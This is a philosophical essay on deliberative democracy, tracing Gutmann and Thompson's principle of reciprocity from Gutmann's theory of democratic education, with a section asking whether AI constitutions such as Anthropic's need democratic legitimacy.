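# From Democratic Education to Deliberative Democracy: The Principle of Reciprocity and the Writing of AI Constitutions

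## How to justify binding rules to people who disagree

Deliberative democracy is a theory about how citizens who disagree can rightfully make laws for one another. Its defenders hold that a majority owes the minority not only a fair count of the votes but also reasons that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could accept. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two American political theorists, gave the theory one of its best-known forms in the 1990s and called its central principle reciprocity. They had legislatures, public agencies and schools in mind. Since 2023 a related question has come up about artificial intelligence, because companies now train AI models to follow written statements of values, which some companies call constitutions. A few have asked members of the public what the statements should contain.

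Suppose a town can afford a clinic or a road but not both, and the road wins by 5,600 votes to 4,400. The 4,400 must pay the same taxes for the road as everyone else, and the council will fine them if they refuse. What makes the decision legitimate, and not simply the larger group getting its way?

John Locke argued in 1690 that the majority's authority comes from consent. In his view, anyone who agrees to join a political community takes on a duty to accept what its majority decides, since an agreement that left each member as free as before would be no agreement at all. David Hume objected that few states began in consent and most began in violence. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that citizens vote on what the common good requires, and that a properly conducted vote gets this right. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), outvoted citizens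 will recognise that they had misjudged the common good and change their minds, so that they obey only their own will.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem offers a mathematical argument for a confidence in voting like Rousseau's. Suppose one of two options is correct, each voter is more likely than not to pick it, and the voters judge independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chances of being right rise with the number of voters. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and 101 voters who are each right only 55 per cent of the time do so with probability of about 84 per cent. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that a correct answer exists. One does exist if the town is quarrelling over whether the road will flood, but this is much less clear if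 the quarrel is over how to weigh the health of a few hundred people against time saved by several thousand.

Other philosophers therefore appeal to fairness instead of correctness. They argue that when people will keep disagreeing about what a good outcome would be, only a fair procedure can make the result legitimate. David Estlund pointed out that flipping a coin is also fair, so fairness alone doesn't explain why people should vote. Thomas Christiano's work suggests the reply that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Deliberative democrats agree that equality is what matters, but they think treating people as equals takes more than a vote and includes explaining to them why they must obey.

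### Combining preferences and exchanging reasons

Gutmann and Thompson define their position against aggregative democracy, their term for views on which collective decisions combine people's preferences as they stand. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the opening chapter of their book *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), they describe two ways to combine them. The town can hold a vote or survey its residents, then choose the more popular project. Or its officials can treat the preferences as data, put a price on each minute of driving saved and each illness caught early, and build whichever project yields the larger net benefit. A vote leaves the decision to the public, while cost-benefit analysis leaves much of it to experts, but neither requires people to defend their preferences. In a vote, a resident who wants the road because it will raise the value of his land counts as much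 as one who wants it because ambulances get stuck in the mud.

Deliberation also requires the landowner to give a reason other than the price of his land to a woman with a sick child who lives an hour from the nearest doctor. He might say that the road would bring the hospital within twenty minutes of every house, and that the last clinic closed because no doctor would stay. She can check both claims, and she can answer that she has no car. The road's supporters might then add a bus to their plan, or nobody might give way and the town might vote 5,600 to 4,400, as it would have done without the discussion. Deliberative democrats expect discussions to end in votes. Their claim is about what the 4,400 should receive before the vote and what they may still do after it.

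The town example shows all four parts of Gutmann and Thompson's definition. Citizens or their representatives justify their decisions to one another, using reasons that are mutually acceptable and generally accessible. The decision binds everyone for the time being, so the council can sign a contract with the road builders. It also stays open to challenge, so the clinic's supporters can bring their case back when the traffic figures are disappointing.

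A reason is accessible if the people it is addressed to can understand and assess its essential content. The case for the road therefore cannot rest on a private revelation, but it can rest on engineers' advice. Gutmann and Thompson hold that citizens may rely on experts if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow, and if citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or a system in which other experts check their work.

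Both aggregative and deliberative democrats can want voters to be informed. Some aggregative methods correct preferences that rest on false information, and an aggregative democrat can send every household a leaflet on construction costs. But these methods don't require the preferences that remain to be defensible to others. Gutmann and Thompson, for their part, don't insist on deliberating about everything. They allow bargaining between interest groups, and even secret operations on executive orders, provided that someone justifies the use of these methods at some point in a deliberative process. Gutmann (2001), in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann*, added that deliberative democracy is more than a process, because people use its principles, including liberty and opportunity, to judge the process and use the process to interpret those principles.

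Theories such as utilitarianism and libertarianism try to settle a moral dispute by showing that rival theories are wrong. Gutmann and Thompson call these first-order theories. Aggregation and deliberation are second-order theories, which offer utilitarians and libertarians ways to live under common laws while they go on disagreeing. Because aggregation and deliberation serve the same purpose, they compete directly, and Gutmann and Thompson's main objection to aggregation is important to their case. They object that it carries over whatever inequalities of power lie behind people's preferences.

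### Two senses of legitimacy

Writers use "legitimacy" to mean either the right to make binding rules (the normative sense) or the belief, among the people subject to the rules, that the rule-makers have this right (the sociological sense).

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of the second sense. For him, a regime is legitimate when its members have faith in it, whether because it has existed for a long time, because they trust its leaders, or because they trust its legality. He used this idea to explain stability, since social orders that people believe in are more stable than those that rest on self-interest or habit. John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, instead wanted a standard for what reasons justify citizens in using coercive power over one another. He answered that they may use it only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable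 and rational, can endorse.

Legitimacy in either sense can exist without the other. If the town clerk miscounts the ballots and nobody finds out, the residents will believe in a decision that nobody had the right to make. If the count is honest but residents come to believe a rumour of fraud, the council has the right to act but residents don't believe it does. A survey of public trust therefore cannot establish normative legitimacy, and proof that the procedure was fair does not show that anyone accepts the result. Some theorists think this distinction is too sharp. David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of those under it. This requires more than their approval, but it does not impose a standard from outside their beliefs.

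Legitimacy in the normative sense also differs from justice. Rawls thought a legitimate institution could be unjust, so the town may decide in the proper way and still build the wrong thing.

Deliberative democracy is primarily a normative claim that people are owed reasons for the rules that bind them. Gutmann and Thompson also predict that people will find hard choices easier to accept, even when they get less than they deserve, if officials have weighed everyone's claims on their merits rather than by bargaining power. Researchers can test this prediction, but finding it false would not show that the losers were owed no reasons.

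### Where the idea came from

Deliberation began as a rather undemocratic ideal. Aristotle thought that ordinary citizens debating together could decide better than experts, yet he preferred aristocracy. When Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that Parliament was a deliberative assembly, he was defending its members' freedom to go against the electors' opinions. John Stuart Mill wanted government by discussion, led by the better educated. According to Gutmann and Thompson, writers firmly linked deliberation to modern democracy only in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher John Dewey was among the first to do so.

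Dewey published *The Public and Its Problems* in 1927, partly to answer sceptics about participatory democracy such as Walter Lippmann, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy*. In its chapter *The Problem of Method*, Dewey conceded that majority rule taken by itself is as foolish as its critics say. But he argued that it "never is merely majority rule", because counting heads forces people to discuss, consult and persuade beforehand. He thought the important thing was how a majority formed, including the debates that preceded it, the changes it made to meet the minority's opinions, and the minority's knowledge that it may win next time. Dewey also argued against government by experts. He said that the man who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it, and that a class of experts that stops hearing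 from the public loses the knowledge it needs.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas did more than anyone to revive the idea after Dewey, and his main work of political philosophy is *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). Social Europe's *Jürgen Habermas Shaped the Postwar Order* credits him as a founder of the view that democratic legitimacy lies in public debate rather than election results. Rawls contributed the idea of public reason, which holds that judges, officials and candidates deciding fundamental questions should rely on political values that all reasonable citizens can share, not on their own religious or philosophical doctrines. The American philosopher Joshua Cohen gave the theory an early and influential formulation in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). He started from the ideal of an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning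 among equal citizens" (quoted in Peter, *Deliberative Democracy*).

Gutmann and Thompson drew on all of this, but came to it through practical disputes. Gutmann taught political theory at Princeton and was later president of the University of Pennsylvania and American ambassador to Germany. Her *Democratic Education* (1987) is about who should have authority over what children learn, a question that regularly divides parents, teachers and governments. Thompson, a specialist in political ethics, founded Harvard's university-wide ethics centre. Together they wrote *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the main statement of their theory, and then the essays in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* They took a middle position between Habermas, whom critics accuse of making basic liberties depend on procedure, and Rawls, whom many read as putting rights before democratic debate. They treat both procedures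 and rights as principles that citizens need but may revise.

### What an AI constitution is

An AI constitution is a written statement of the values and rules that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word from an immense body of text. Developers then train them to behave as helpful assistants, and they use the constitution at this stage. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the original method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. In the first of its two stages, the model answers a prompt, often one designed to draw out something harmful. The researchers then have it criticise its answer using a principle from the constitution and rewrite the answer to remove the fault, and they train the model on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the model writes pairs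 of answers, and an AI model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a scoring system, and then adjust the model towards answers that score well. AI judgements based on the written principles thus replace some of the judgements that human raters previously made about which answers were better.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations in which the text might be relevant and rankings of possible responses. Training on the text shapes the model's tendencies imperfectly, whereas a citizen reads a statute and then obeys or breaks it. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim that Claude follows the constitution every time, according to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort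 to safeguard humanity* (2026).

People disagree about what such a text should contain, much as the town disagrees about the road. They disagree, for example, about whether a model should give its own opinion on abortion when asked, or help with something legal that many people think wrong. The developer decides for a great many users who would have chosen differently and had no vote. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who reviewed Claude's constitution before its release, noted at the same event that Anthropic does not claim to have a constitution in the lawyer's sense, one "flowing from the governed". In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, the technical field concerned with whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns by what right someone sets them. A model could behave impeccably without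 its developer having shown any right to set its objectives. However, Abiri means legitimacy in the sociological sense, which concerns whether people accept the developer's authority, and a developer might win that acceptance through good publicity without acquiring any right to set the rules.

The comparison with a town can mislead, because a developer cannot fine anyone and a user who dislikes one model can try another. If legitimacy is about justifying coercion, as it was for Rawls, one could reasonably doubt that an AI constitution needs it any more than a newspaper's style guide does. Abiri replies that the leading developers set conditions on speech and access to information worldwide, so they hold something close to public authority without public authorisation. This argument is stronger when people cannot easily switch models. For example, a patient whose clinic uses a model to decide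 who sees the doctor first did not choose it, and may not know which one it is.

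## Conscious social reproduction in Gutmann's theory of education, 1987–1993

The outvoted residents can reopen the clinic question only if they know how to argue their case. They need to read the traffic figures, notice when the council's reasons are poor, and get neighbours who disagree to listen. People acquire these abilities largely in childhood, when others decide what they learn. Gutmann addressed this problem in *Democratic Education* (1987), several years before she and Thompson wrote about reciprocity. Princeton University Press describes the book as the first book-length study of the democratic theory of education.

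Children pose a problem for the view that rule-makers owe reasons to the people they bind. A seven-year-old had no vote on compulsory schooling and cannot weigh the arguments for it. By the time she can, her schooling will have helped form her judgement.

### Who may shape future citizens

Gutmann develops her account of who should have this authority by criticizing three older ones. In Plato's "family state", rulers who know the good life train every child to pursue it, and so impose it on people who have not been persuaded of it. In Locke's "state of families", parents alone decide, and some, such as racist parents, will not equip their children to reason about politics. In Mill's "state of individuals", neutral educators try to keep as many choices open to children as possible, but most people also want children to acquire a good character.

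Gutmann instead divides authority over education among parents, teachers and citizens. *Supplement For Third Class*, a set of Florida International University course notes that quotes the book at length, gives her reasons. Parents should have a share because they pass on a particular way of life, and professional teachers because they help children to understand and judge ways of life that their families don't favour. Citizens should have a share because they have an interest in disposing children towards lives in which people share the rights and duties of citizenship.

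Gutmann does not claim that this division produces the best possible education. She says each citizen may have a moral ideal of education but can turn it directly into policy only if all the other citizens agree. Since they don't, a democratic theory has to settle who decides and within what limits. *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988), a legal scholar's review of the book, identifies its basic principle as democratic control, under which a popular decision about schools stands even if it is in some objective sense mistaken. Gutmann thinks self-government has value for people apart from its results, so her case for majority rule doesn't depend, as Condorcet's does, on majorities tending to be right.

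In *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), Gutmann restated the theory as an answer to a dispute between freedom and virtue. On one side are communitarians, who want schools to teach a shared conception of the good life, and on the other are liberals, who want schools to stay neutral between such conceptions. She objects that every society united by one comprehensive idea of the good has been repressive, and complains that communitarians would like to live in Salem without believing in witches. For the liberal side, she quotes the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, who denied that adults may sort future citizens as master gardeners sort weeds from flowers.

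Gutmann thinks we don't have to choose between these positions. Teaching a child to be honest and self-disciplined makes some ways of life less likely for her but doesn't commit her to a single one, and freedom is worth more among people who have these virtues. She also objects to neutrality on grounds of authority. Many citizens reasonably value virtue as well as freedom, and a philosopher who insists on neutral schools overrules them without an argument they could be expected to find decisive.

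### Why there is no collective self

Gutmann avoided the common description of democracy as collective self-determination because, in her words, "there is no 'collective self' to be determined". There are many individuals, who must find a fair way to share the good and bad things in their society. She also thought the idea of a collective self was dangerous. If the state were the self of the whole society, its policies would define what is best for each member, and a citizen who objected would be wrong about her own interests.

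On Gutmann's view, the 4,400 people who wanted the clinic lost the vote but may still be right that it would have served them better. She holds that a person's interests can be judged by standards independent of what the public decides, and that individuals are generally better judges of their own interests than collectivities are. On the reading of Rousseau described earlier, these voters should instead conclude from the vote that they had misjudged the common good.

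Gutmann instead proposed "conscious social reproduction", the ideal of citizens knowingly shaping the future of their society together. A society reproduces itself whenever one generation brings up the next, whether or not anyone intends it. Gutmann wanted everyone to take part in this process, and to do so deliberately. She used the phrase for the aim of both democracy and democratic education, because she thought they shared the same aim.

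Individuals who have no common self still need a reason to make decisions together. In 1987 Gutmann found that reason in a commitment. People disagree about what schools should teach, but they are committed to re-creating the society they share and to reaching some agreement on how. The teacher who wrote the FIU notes asks whom this "we" includes, and whether everyone in it really has the commitment. Gutmann partly concedes the point, saying that her theory commands Americans' allegiance to the extent that they share the commitment, or insist on living in a way that requires others to share it. The second condition covers many people who would deny meeting the first, such as a parent who rejects common schools but relies on common courts and roads. It doesn't cover a sect that wants only to be left alone, so Gutmann needs a separate argument about what the sect owes its own children.

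### Three principles from the words of the ideal

Gutmann's argument for her principles in the 1987 book is long. As Sherry reconstructs it, Gutmann takes from Mill the idea that citizens must learn to deliberate critically, from Plato the idea that they must learn the values of democracy, and from Locke the idea that they need ties to their own communities. Her argument in the 1993 essay is much shorter, and asks what each part of the phrase "conscious social reproduction" requires.

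A society reproduces itself consciously only if its members can consider other ways of living, so one that continues unchanged because its schools have kept everyone from picturing an alternative does not qualify. From this requirement Gutmann derives nonrepression, the rule that no one may use education to stifle rational consideration of different ways of life. The rule applies to parents, churches and majorities as well as to officials. It also requires schools to build up the ability to consider alternatives, so they may teach honesty, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, without which people cannot reason together. Punishing bullying and clearing a school library of books about other religions both shape pupils, but only the second violates the rule.

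In the essay, Gutmann says that schools may not "unnecessarily" restrict deliberation. She gives no test for which restrictions a school needs, so that is left to judgement.

Conscious social reproduction must also be the work of the whole society. If schools prepare the children of one group to govern and the rest to obey, then one segment of society is reproducing all of it. Gutmann's rule of nondiscrimination therefore forbids denying any educable child an educational good on irrelevant grounds. She regards discrimination as a quiet form of repression, because a group that gets a worse education may lose the ability, and sometimes the wish, to take part in politics. Her main example is the history of African Americans. She argues on the same basis that a government which pays private bodies to run its schools remains responsible for upholding both rules, just as it would remain responsible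 for public safety if it hired a private police force.

Under Gutmann's 1987 theory, the principle of nondiscrimination allows a community to spend more on some pupils than on others, provided that the worst-off still receive an education adequate for taking part in politics. An adequate education gives school-leavers the skills and information to think about democratic politics and to keep improving through practice, a standard Sherry calls fuzzy. It is unclear, for example, whether a school-leaver who can follow a televised debate but cannot read a town budget would meet it. Since communities may do as they like above the threshold, the principle's practical effect depends largely on where the threshold lies.

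The last principle, democratic deliberation, comes from the word "reproduction", which Gutmann distinguishes from replication. Citizens need not copy what they inherited, and they must not copy practices that are repressive or discriminatory. Her examples are Americans who have no say in how their workplaces run, and Soviet citizens, who could not vote in multi-party elections. Under this principle, adults in a society that may change itself need institutions in which to discuss and decide the changes, and children need enough practice to use those institutions later.

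The step to deliberation follows less strictly than the other two. A society can change by decree, through the market, or by votes that nobody discusses. The aggregative democrat of the previous section could agree that citizens should shape their society knowingly, that none should be left out, and that the past does not bind them, and still decide by counting their preferences. To rule this out, Gutmann has to assume that consciously shaping the future means reasoning about it with others. She does so in the same essay, where she describes the democratic ideal as citizens "sharing in deliberatively determining the future shape of their society". The derivation is better read as an explanation of what the ideal contains than as a proof. This fits her 1987 presentation of the theory as a guide to moral reasoning, not a system of axioms from which policies follow.

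### How schools teach deliberation

Gutmann gives two illustrations of how deliberation could be taught. One is the Laboratory School that Dewey ran at the University of Chicago, where even the youngest pupils made some decisions and had some responsibility for school life. Pupils did not vote on the curriculum or on hiring, but they practised the skills they would need as citizens through tasks suited to their age.

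Gutmann insists on this limit. Hauptli's later notes, *Supplement for the Fifth Class* (2026), explain that in her view a democratic school cannot itself be a democracy, because pupils who were ready to govern as citizens would no longer need to be pupils. She admits she lacks the evidence to say how much democracy inside a school is needed to form active citizens. She argues for more of it because American schools are mostly autocratic and few Americans take part in politics. That is suggestive at best, since low turnout has other possible causes, such as registration rules and uncompetitive elections.

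Gutmann also departs from Dewey. Thayer-Bacon (2018), in *Amy Gutmann and liberal, deliberative democracy*, presents her as amending and extending his conception of democracy in education. One amendment concerns his maxim that a community should want for all its children what the best and wisest parents want for theirs. According to Sherry, Gutmann found this insufficiently democratic because it holds communities to an abstract idea of what wise parents would choose. In her view, a community has the authority to choose otherwise after proper discussion, even if Dewey would consider the choice wrong.

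Her other example is a history lesson at a public high school in Brooklyn, which the education historian Diane Ravitch observed and described. The teacher asked the class whether the United States had been right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. He kept asking the students why they thought so and how they knew, rather than lecturing, and they argued heatedly, most of them trying out more than one position. By the end they had covered a good deal of American foreign and domestic politics during the war.

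Gutmann valued the lesson more for the practice it gave students in arguing about politics with people whose reasonable differences they respect than for the knowledge they gained. She contrasted it with conventional civics and history courses, which, according to the research she cites, have little effect on students' political knowledge, interest in politics, or tolerance. That research, published in 1974, supports her complaint about ordinary courses but does not show that lessons like the one in Brooklyn do better. Her only evidence for that is what one observer saw in one classroom.

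Gutmann thinks schools have to teach moral character as well as reasoning, because people who reason well but lack character are sophists of the worst sort, who present their own interests in moral language, and people of firm character who cannot reason follow habit and authority. In the book, she says that example does more to develop character and direct instruction does more to develop reasoning.

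### Limiting a majority for the sake of later ones

Suppose the town votes, by 6,000 to 4,000, to remove from its schools every sympathetic account of a religion other than the majority's. The count is honest and everyone had a chance to speak. Gutmann still thinks the decision illegitimate, because the children in those schools will be voters in ten or fifteen years and the vote has damaged their ability to consider how they want to live and what laws they want. It has therefore deprived a future public of some of the power that today's public is using. Her argument does not depend on a theory of rights that stands above democracy. In a phrase that FIU quotes, the two rules limit democratic authority "in the name of democracy itself".

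Gutmann's argument resembles the familiar one against a majority that votes to cancel the next election, but she extends it from the ballot to the abilities that make a ballot useful. She defines a democratic society as one whose adults are, and continue to be, "equipped by their education and authorized by political structures to ...". The requirement that they continue to be so makes democracy something a society does over time, so a single vote can be undemocratic if it disables later ones. Sherry thought constitutional lawyers should take note. They had long looked for a principled limit on majority rule, with little success, and Gutmann had drawn one from the purposes of democracy.

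Someone who equates democracy with majority rule will say that Gutmann has built her preferred limits into the definition. She can reply that even a strict majoritarian has to care who will be in the next majority and whether they can understand what they vote on, because otherwise the theory gives no reason to prefer elections to a lottery. This reply shows that some limit is needed, but not that it falls exactly where she draws it.

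In practice, Gutmann leaves majorities a lot of freedom. They may choose textbooks and adopt affirmative action, but may not ban library books arbitrarily or require the teaching of creationism. She would rather improve how school boards make decisions than strike the decisions down afterwards, partly because a better process also educates the adults. Teachers, in her view, have a special duty to uphold nonrepression against local majorities. She tentatively argues that judges should enforce racial desegregation of schools, because legislators could not safely support busing even though parents whose children had been bused were often satisfied with it.

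The two limiting rules can also conflict. Most American elementary school teachers in the 1980s were women and most administrators were men, which, in a phrase Gutmann borrows, taught children that "men rule women and women rule children". She would let schools treat gender as a job qualification until the pattern broke down. The policy helps children question a stereotype, as nonrepression requires, but it also distributes jobs by sex. Sherry objects that Gutmann never explains how this is compatible with nondiscrimination. The definition of nondiscrimination allows an answer, since sex would be relevant to the job if seeing women in charge were part of what the school had to teach. But then much depends on who decides which grounds are relevant.

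### Whether the argument is circular

Gutmann says that democratic government and democratic education depend on each other. She allows that each can exist alone in a weakened form, so a society can begin with one before it has the other. Adults whose schools taught them blind obedience can still vote, and she thinks freeing them from authoritarian rule is worth great risks. But she warns of the danger in countries where schools have kept religious intolerance and ethnic hatred alive.

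Education can also be good in some ways without democracy. For thirteen centuries imperial China supported schools and chose its officials by examination, and at its best this system let able people rise. In Gutmann's view, it lacked the right of citizens to decide how the state should educate their children, and therefore the strongest political reason for teaching children to deliberate. So a society can start with poor education and weak democracy and use each to improve the other. This is not paradoxical, but nothing guarantees that the improvement will begin.

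A circle in the justification would be more serious. If democracy were good only because it supported a certain education, and that education good only because it supported democracy, someone who valued neither would have been given no reason to value either. Gutmann avoided this by rejecting a defence of democracy that was popular at the time. The philosophers Richard Rorty and Michael Walzer had argued that democracy has priority over philosophy, meaning that what citizens decide is right takes precedence over what philosophers prove to be right. Gutmann thought this view misdescribed both democracy and philosophy, and weakened the case for democracy because the best case for it is philosophical.

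Gutmann argues that a good life must be one that a person lives from the inside and accepts as her own, and that any credible standard of a good life leaves some choices to the person living it. Philosophers therefore cannot give citizens a good society, any more than parents can give their children a good life. The argument derives self-government from what makes a life good, so it does not presuppose democracy. But it depends on its first premise, which a follower of Plato would reject, holding that a well-ordered life is good for people whether or not they recognise it.

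None of this gives philosophers a right to overrule voters. Hauptli quotes Gutmann as saying in the book that she is convinced even philosophers as wise as Plato and Rousseau were wrong about education. Anyone who wants to compel parents and citizens to educate children against their convictions, for any purpose other than preserving democratic and parental freedoms, would have to be wiser than they were.

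The circle is hardest to escape with consent. A state teaches children that democracy is good, and later cites their support as adults as a sign that it governs rightly. Such support would give the state legitimacy in the sociological sense, but it would be poor evidence of normative legitimacy, because the state helped to produce it. Gutmann's safeguard is nonrepression, which requires schools to teach children to think critically about authority as well as to respect it. The more seriously pupils have examined the case against their form of government, the better evidence their later approval provides. She concedes that the civic virtues will bias children towards some ways of life, so the approval is never wholly independent. Parents who bring up a child in their own faith face the same difficulty, and few people conclude that an adult's faith is therefore worthless.

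### The child's own interests

Some critics who accept much of Gutmann's advice on civic education think she has the priorities of education wrong. They argue that by putting conscious social reproduction at the centre, she values schooling mainly for its contribution to collective decisions and leaves too little room for what each child needs to live well. A child has a prospective interest in autonomy, the ability to run her own life as an adult, and this interest would matter even if she never voted or went to a meeting.

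Their best example is sex education. Gutmann lets a local majority decide whether its schools will offer it, and where schools do, she considers letting pupils opt out if they or their parents object. A fourteen-year-old girl in a district that has voted against it may get excellent lessons on the constitution and on Hiroshima, and grow up well able to deliberate. She may also become pregnant at sixteen because nobody told her how to avoid it. If we judge her schooling by whether she can take part in politics, it has not clearly failed her.

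The best reply is that conscious social reproduction was never only about politics. Gutmann argued in the 1987 book that a democratic state owes children an education adequate for choosing among good lives as well as for participating in government. In 1993 she wrote that nonrepression requires schools to form people who can choose rationally, "one might say 'autonomously'", among ways of life, and that democratic education cultivates both personal and political autonomy. She paired the aims again in *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (Gutmann 2021), a reprint of a 2010 essay, where she wants schools to educate children for civic equality and for the freedom to choose their way of life. She also condemns groups that treat children as mere vehicles for passing on their power or culture.

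This reply saves the principle but somewhat weakens her treatment of the example. If nonrepression protects a child's ability to choose how to live, then it surely covers knowledge of sex and contraception, and a district should not be free to withhold that knowledge. Gutmann could appeal to her distinction between an ideal of education and the authority to impose it, and say that a citizen who wants sex education in schools should persuade the others. But she does not leave arbitrary book bans to be settled by persuasion, and the girl's interest in knowing about pregnancy seems at least as weighty as her interest in an uncensored library.

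Part of the objection still stands. Music, sport and the pleasure of understanding physics help people to flourish, and neither of the two rules protects them. Gutmann agrees that citizens value schools for such things, but in her theory the community decides whether to provide them, and children have no claim to them beyond what the threshold secures. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one trusts local majorities, compared with anyone else, to make such decisions for children.

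### Deliberation without a test for reasons

In the Brooklyn classroom, one student might say that the bomb was right because it saved more lives than it took, another that it was wrong because most of the victims were civilians, and a third that God had delivered the enemy into American hands. Gutmann's principles require the teacher to let all three speak and to question each of them closely. That is enough in a lesson, because nobody has to obey the conclusion. But a legislature passes laws, and the people on the losing side will want to know whether anybody could properly use the reasons behind a law to bind them. In 1987 and 1993, Gutmann describes good deliberation as rational, critical and respectful of reasonable differences, but she offers no general test of the reasons people give.

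She comes closest in her discussion of creationism, where she argues that public schools may teach by secular standards of reasoning but not by religious ones. Although secular standards are not neutral among religions, they are better for a common education because they are, in words that Hauptli quotes, "both a fairer and a firmer basis for peacefully reconciling our differences". Sherry thought this too indirect and argued instead that teaching creationism discourages critical thought, because the sects that want it taught regard their account as beyond dispute, whereas scientists keep testing the theory of evolution.

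A theologian might spend forty years questioning her own tradition and still conclude from scripture that a practice is wrong. Her reasoning is critical enough to satisfy Sherry, but on Gutmann's view using it to justify a law is a problem, because citizens outside the tradition have no reason to accept its starting point. Gutmann's remark about fairness is thus the beginning of a test that takes into account the people who hear a reason as well as the person who gives it. She applied this test in 1987 to what schools teach, and extended it only in the 1990s, with Thompson, to the reasons citizens give one another for laws.

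## Reciprocity as a test for public reasons, 1990–1999

During the 1990s, Gutmann and Thompson developed a general test for the reasons behind laws, first in the article *Moral Conflict and Political Consensus* (1990) and then in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which covers abortion, health care, welfare and hiring as well as schools. In *What is it Like to be a Deliberative Democrat?* (1998), Pamental read the book as supplying a theory of public deliberation that *Democratic Education* had lacked. He argued that Gutmann had explained how a democracy must distribute education, but not the "public reason" that educated citizens were to use to settle policy questions.

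Gutmann and Thompson trace moral disagreement in politics to four sources. Money and other goods are scarce, most people put their own interests first, some values are incompatible, and everybody's understanding is incomplete. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* they point out that even perfectly altruistic people in a society of abundance would disagree about abortion, because it sets the value of life against the value of liberty. They don't claim that deliberation removes any of these sources, and they don't wait for philosophers to find moral foundations everyone accepts. Citizens have to justify their decisions "here and now", and to do that they need to know what counts as a justification.

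### The moral and empirical requirements

Reciprocity rests on what Gutmann and Thompson call "the capacity to seek fair terms of social cooperation for their own sake". People with this capacity want rules that others can reasonably live under, even when they could impose worse ones. Reciprocity places a moral requirement and an empirical one on their political claims.

The moral requirement of reciprocity is that citizens support their claims with reasons that others who also seek fair terms of cooperation could accept in principle. *Democracy and Disagreement* (2010), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of someone who defends national health care because every citizen should have certain basic opportunities. An opponent may think the taxes are too high, or doubt that a government can run hospitals, but he understands the value of opportunity and probably shares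 it. If she says instead that God has commanded national health care, he cannot assess her reason unless he already shares her faith.

Some religious citizens answer that their reasons are open to everyone, since anyone who lived a spiritual life like theirs would see that those reasons are true. Gutmann and Thompson reply that this requires people to adopt the speaker's way of life before they can judge her argument. A citizen who seeks fair terms would not ask that of people she means to bind by law.

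In Gutmann and Thompson's wording, "in principle" means that the test is whether a person looking for fair terms could accept the reason. Pamental at one point takes the requirement to rule out any claim that rests on premises the listener rejects. That reading is too strong, because a landowner could then veto any tax by rejecting every premise that might cost him money. Under Gutmann and Thompson's test, his refusal doesn't count if he is only looking after his land. Somebody must then judge who is looking for fair terms, a point critics have emphasized.

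Under the empirical requirement, factual claims in moral arguments must be consistent with "relatively reliable methods of inquiry". Where no method can settle a question, the claim must at least be plausible. For example, an engineer can check whether the town's new road would bring the hospital within twenty minutes of every house, but no one can check whether it would bring bad luck.

A claim can meet this requirement and still be false. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or would soon have them. Gutmann and Thompson say that most of its arguments appealed to evidence and beliefs that almost anyone could assess, although some relied on secret intelligence. They accept the use of secret evidence if officials can justify the secrecy and others can challenge the evidence later. This evidence did not hold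 up when challenged. Gutmann and Thompson conclude that if a government's main reason for war proves false, and especially if it proves deceptive, people may question the government's respect for its citizens as well as its case for the war.

### Prudence and impartiality

Under reciprocity, reasons must be moral in form and mutually acceptable in content. Gutmann and Thompson compare it with prudence, which seeks mutually acceptable terms without requiring moral reasons, and with impartiality, which requires moral reasons that need not be acceptable to others.

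Under prudence, citizens bargain for their own advantage and settle on what political theorists call a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps out of self-interest. The clinic's supporters might agree not to fight the road in return for a visiting nurse. If both sides prefer the deal to no deal, a defender of prudence sees no need for a moral argument. But the terms depend on how much trouble each side can make. If the clinic's supporters are too few or too poor to make any, they will get no nurse, and on this view they have no grounds for complaint. Gutmann and Thompson think citizens owe one another more than this kind of bargaining.

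Gutmann and Thompson still leave room for bargaining. In the 1993 debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, Senator Frank Lautenberg argued that the treaty would hurt the most vulnerable American workers. Senator Bill Bradley argued that rejecting it would hurt vulnerable workers in both the United States and Mexico. The senators shared a moral aim, but the evidence could not show which was right about the means. Gutmann and Thompson think it is better in such a case to make deals than to leave the question open, provided someone judges the combined result on its merits.

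Gutmann and Thompson also allow bargaining when others refuse to deliberate. A candidate who wants to end campaign donations from political action committees need not turn them down while her opponent takes them. She may not lie, in their view, even if her opponent does. Gutmann and Thompson would rather change institutions so that fair dealing no longer puts people at a disadvantage, which is why they treat reciprocity as a quality of institutions as well as of individuals.

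Impartiality is the more attractive rival to reciprocity, since people who follow it argue from morality rather than from their own interests. They look for reasons that would hold for anyone in a relevantly similar situation. To justify a policy, its supporters need only prove that it is right from this impersonal point of view. On this view, continuing disagreement is a sign that somebody has reasoned badly. Utilitarians often argue this way, and so do some communitarians within their own communities.

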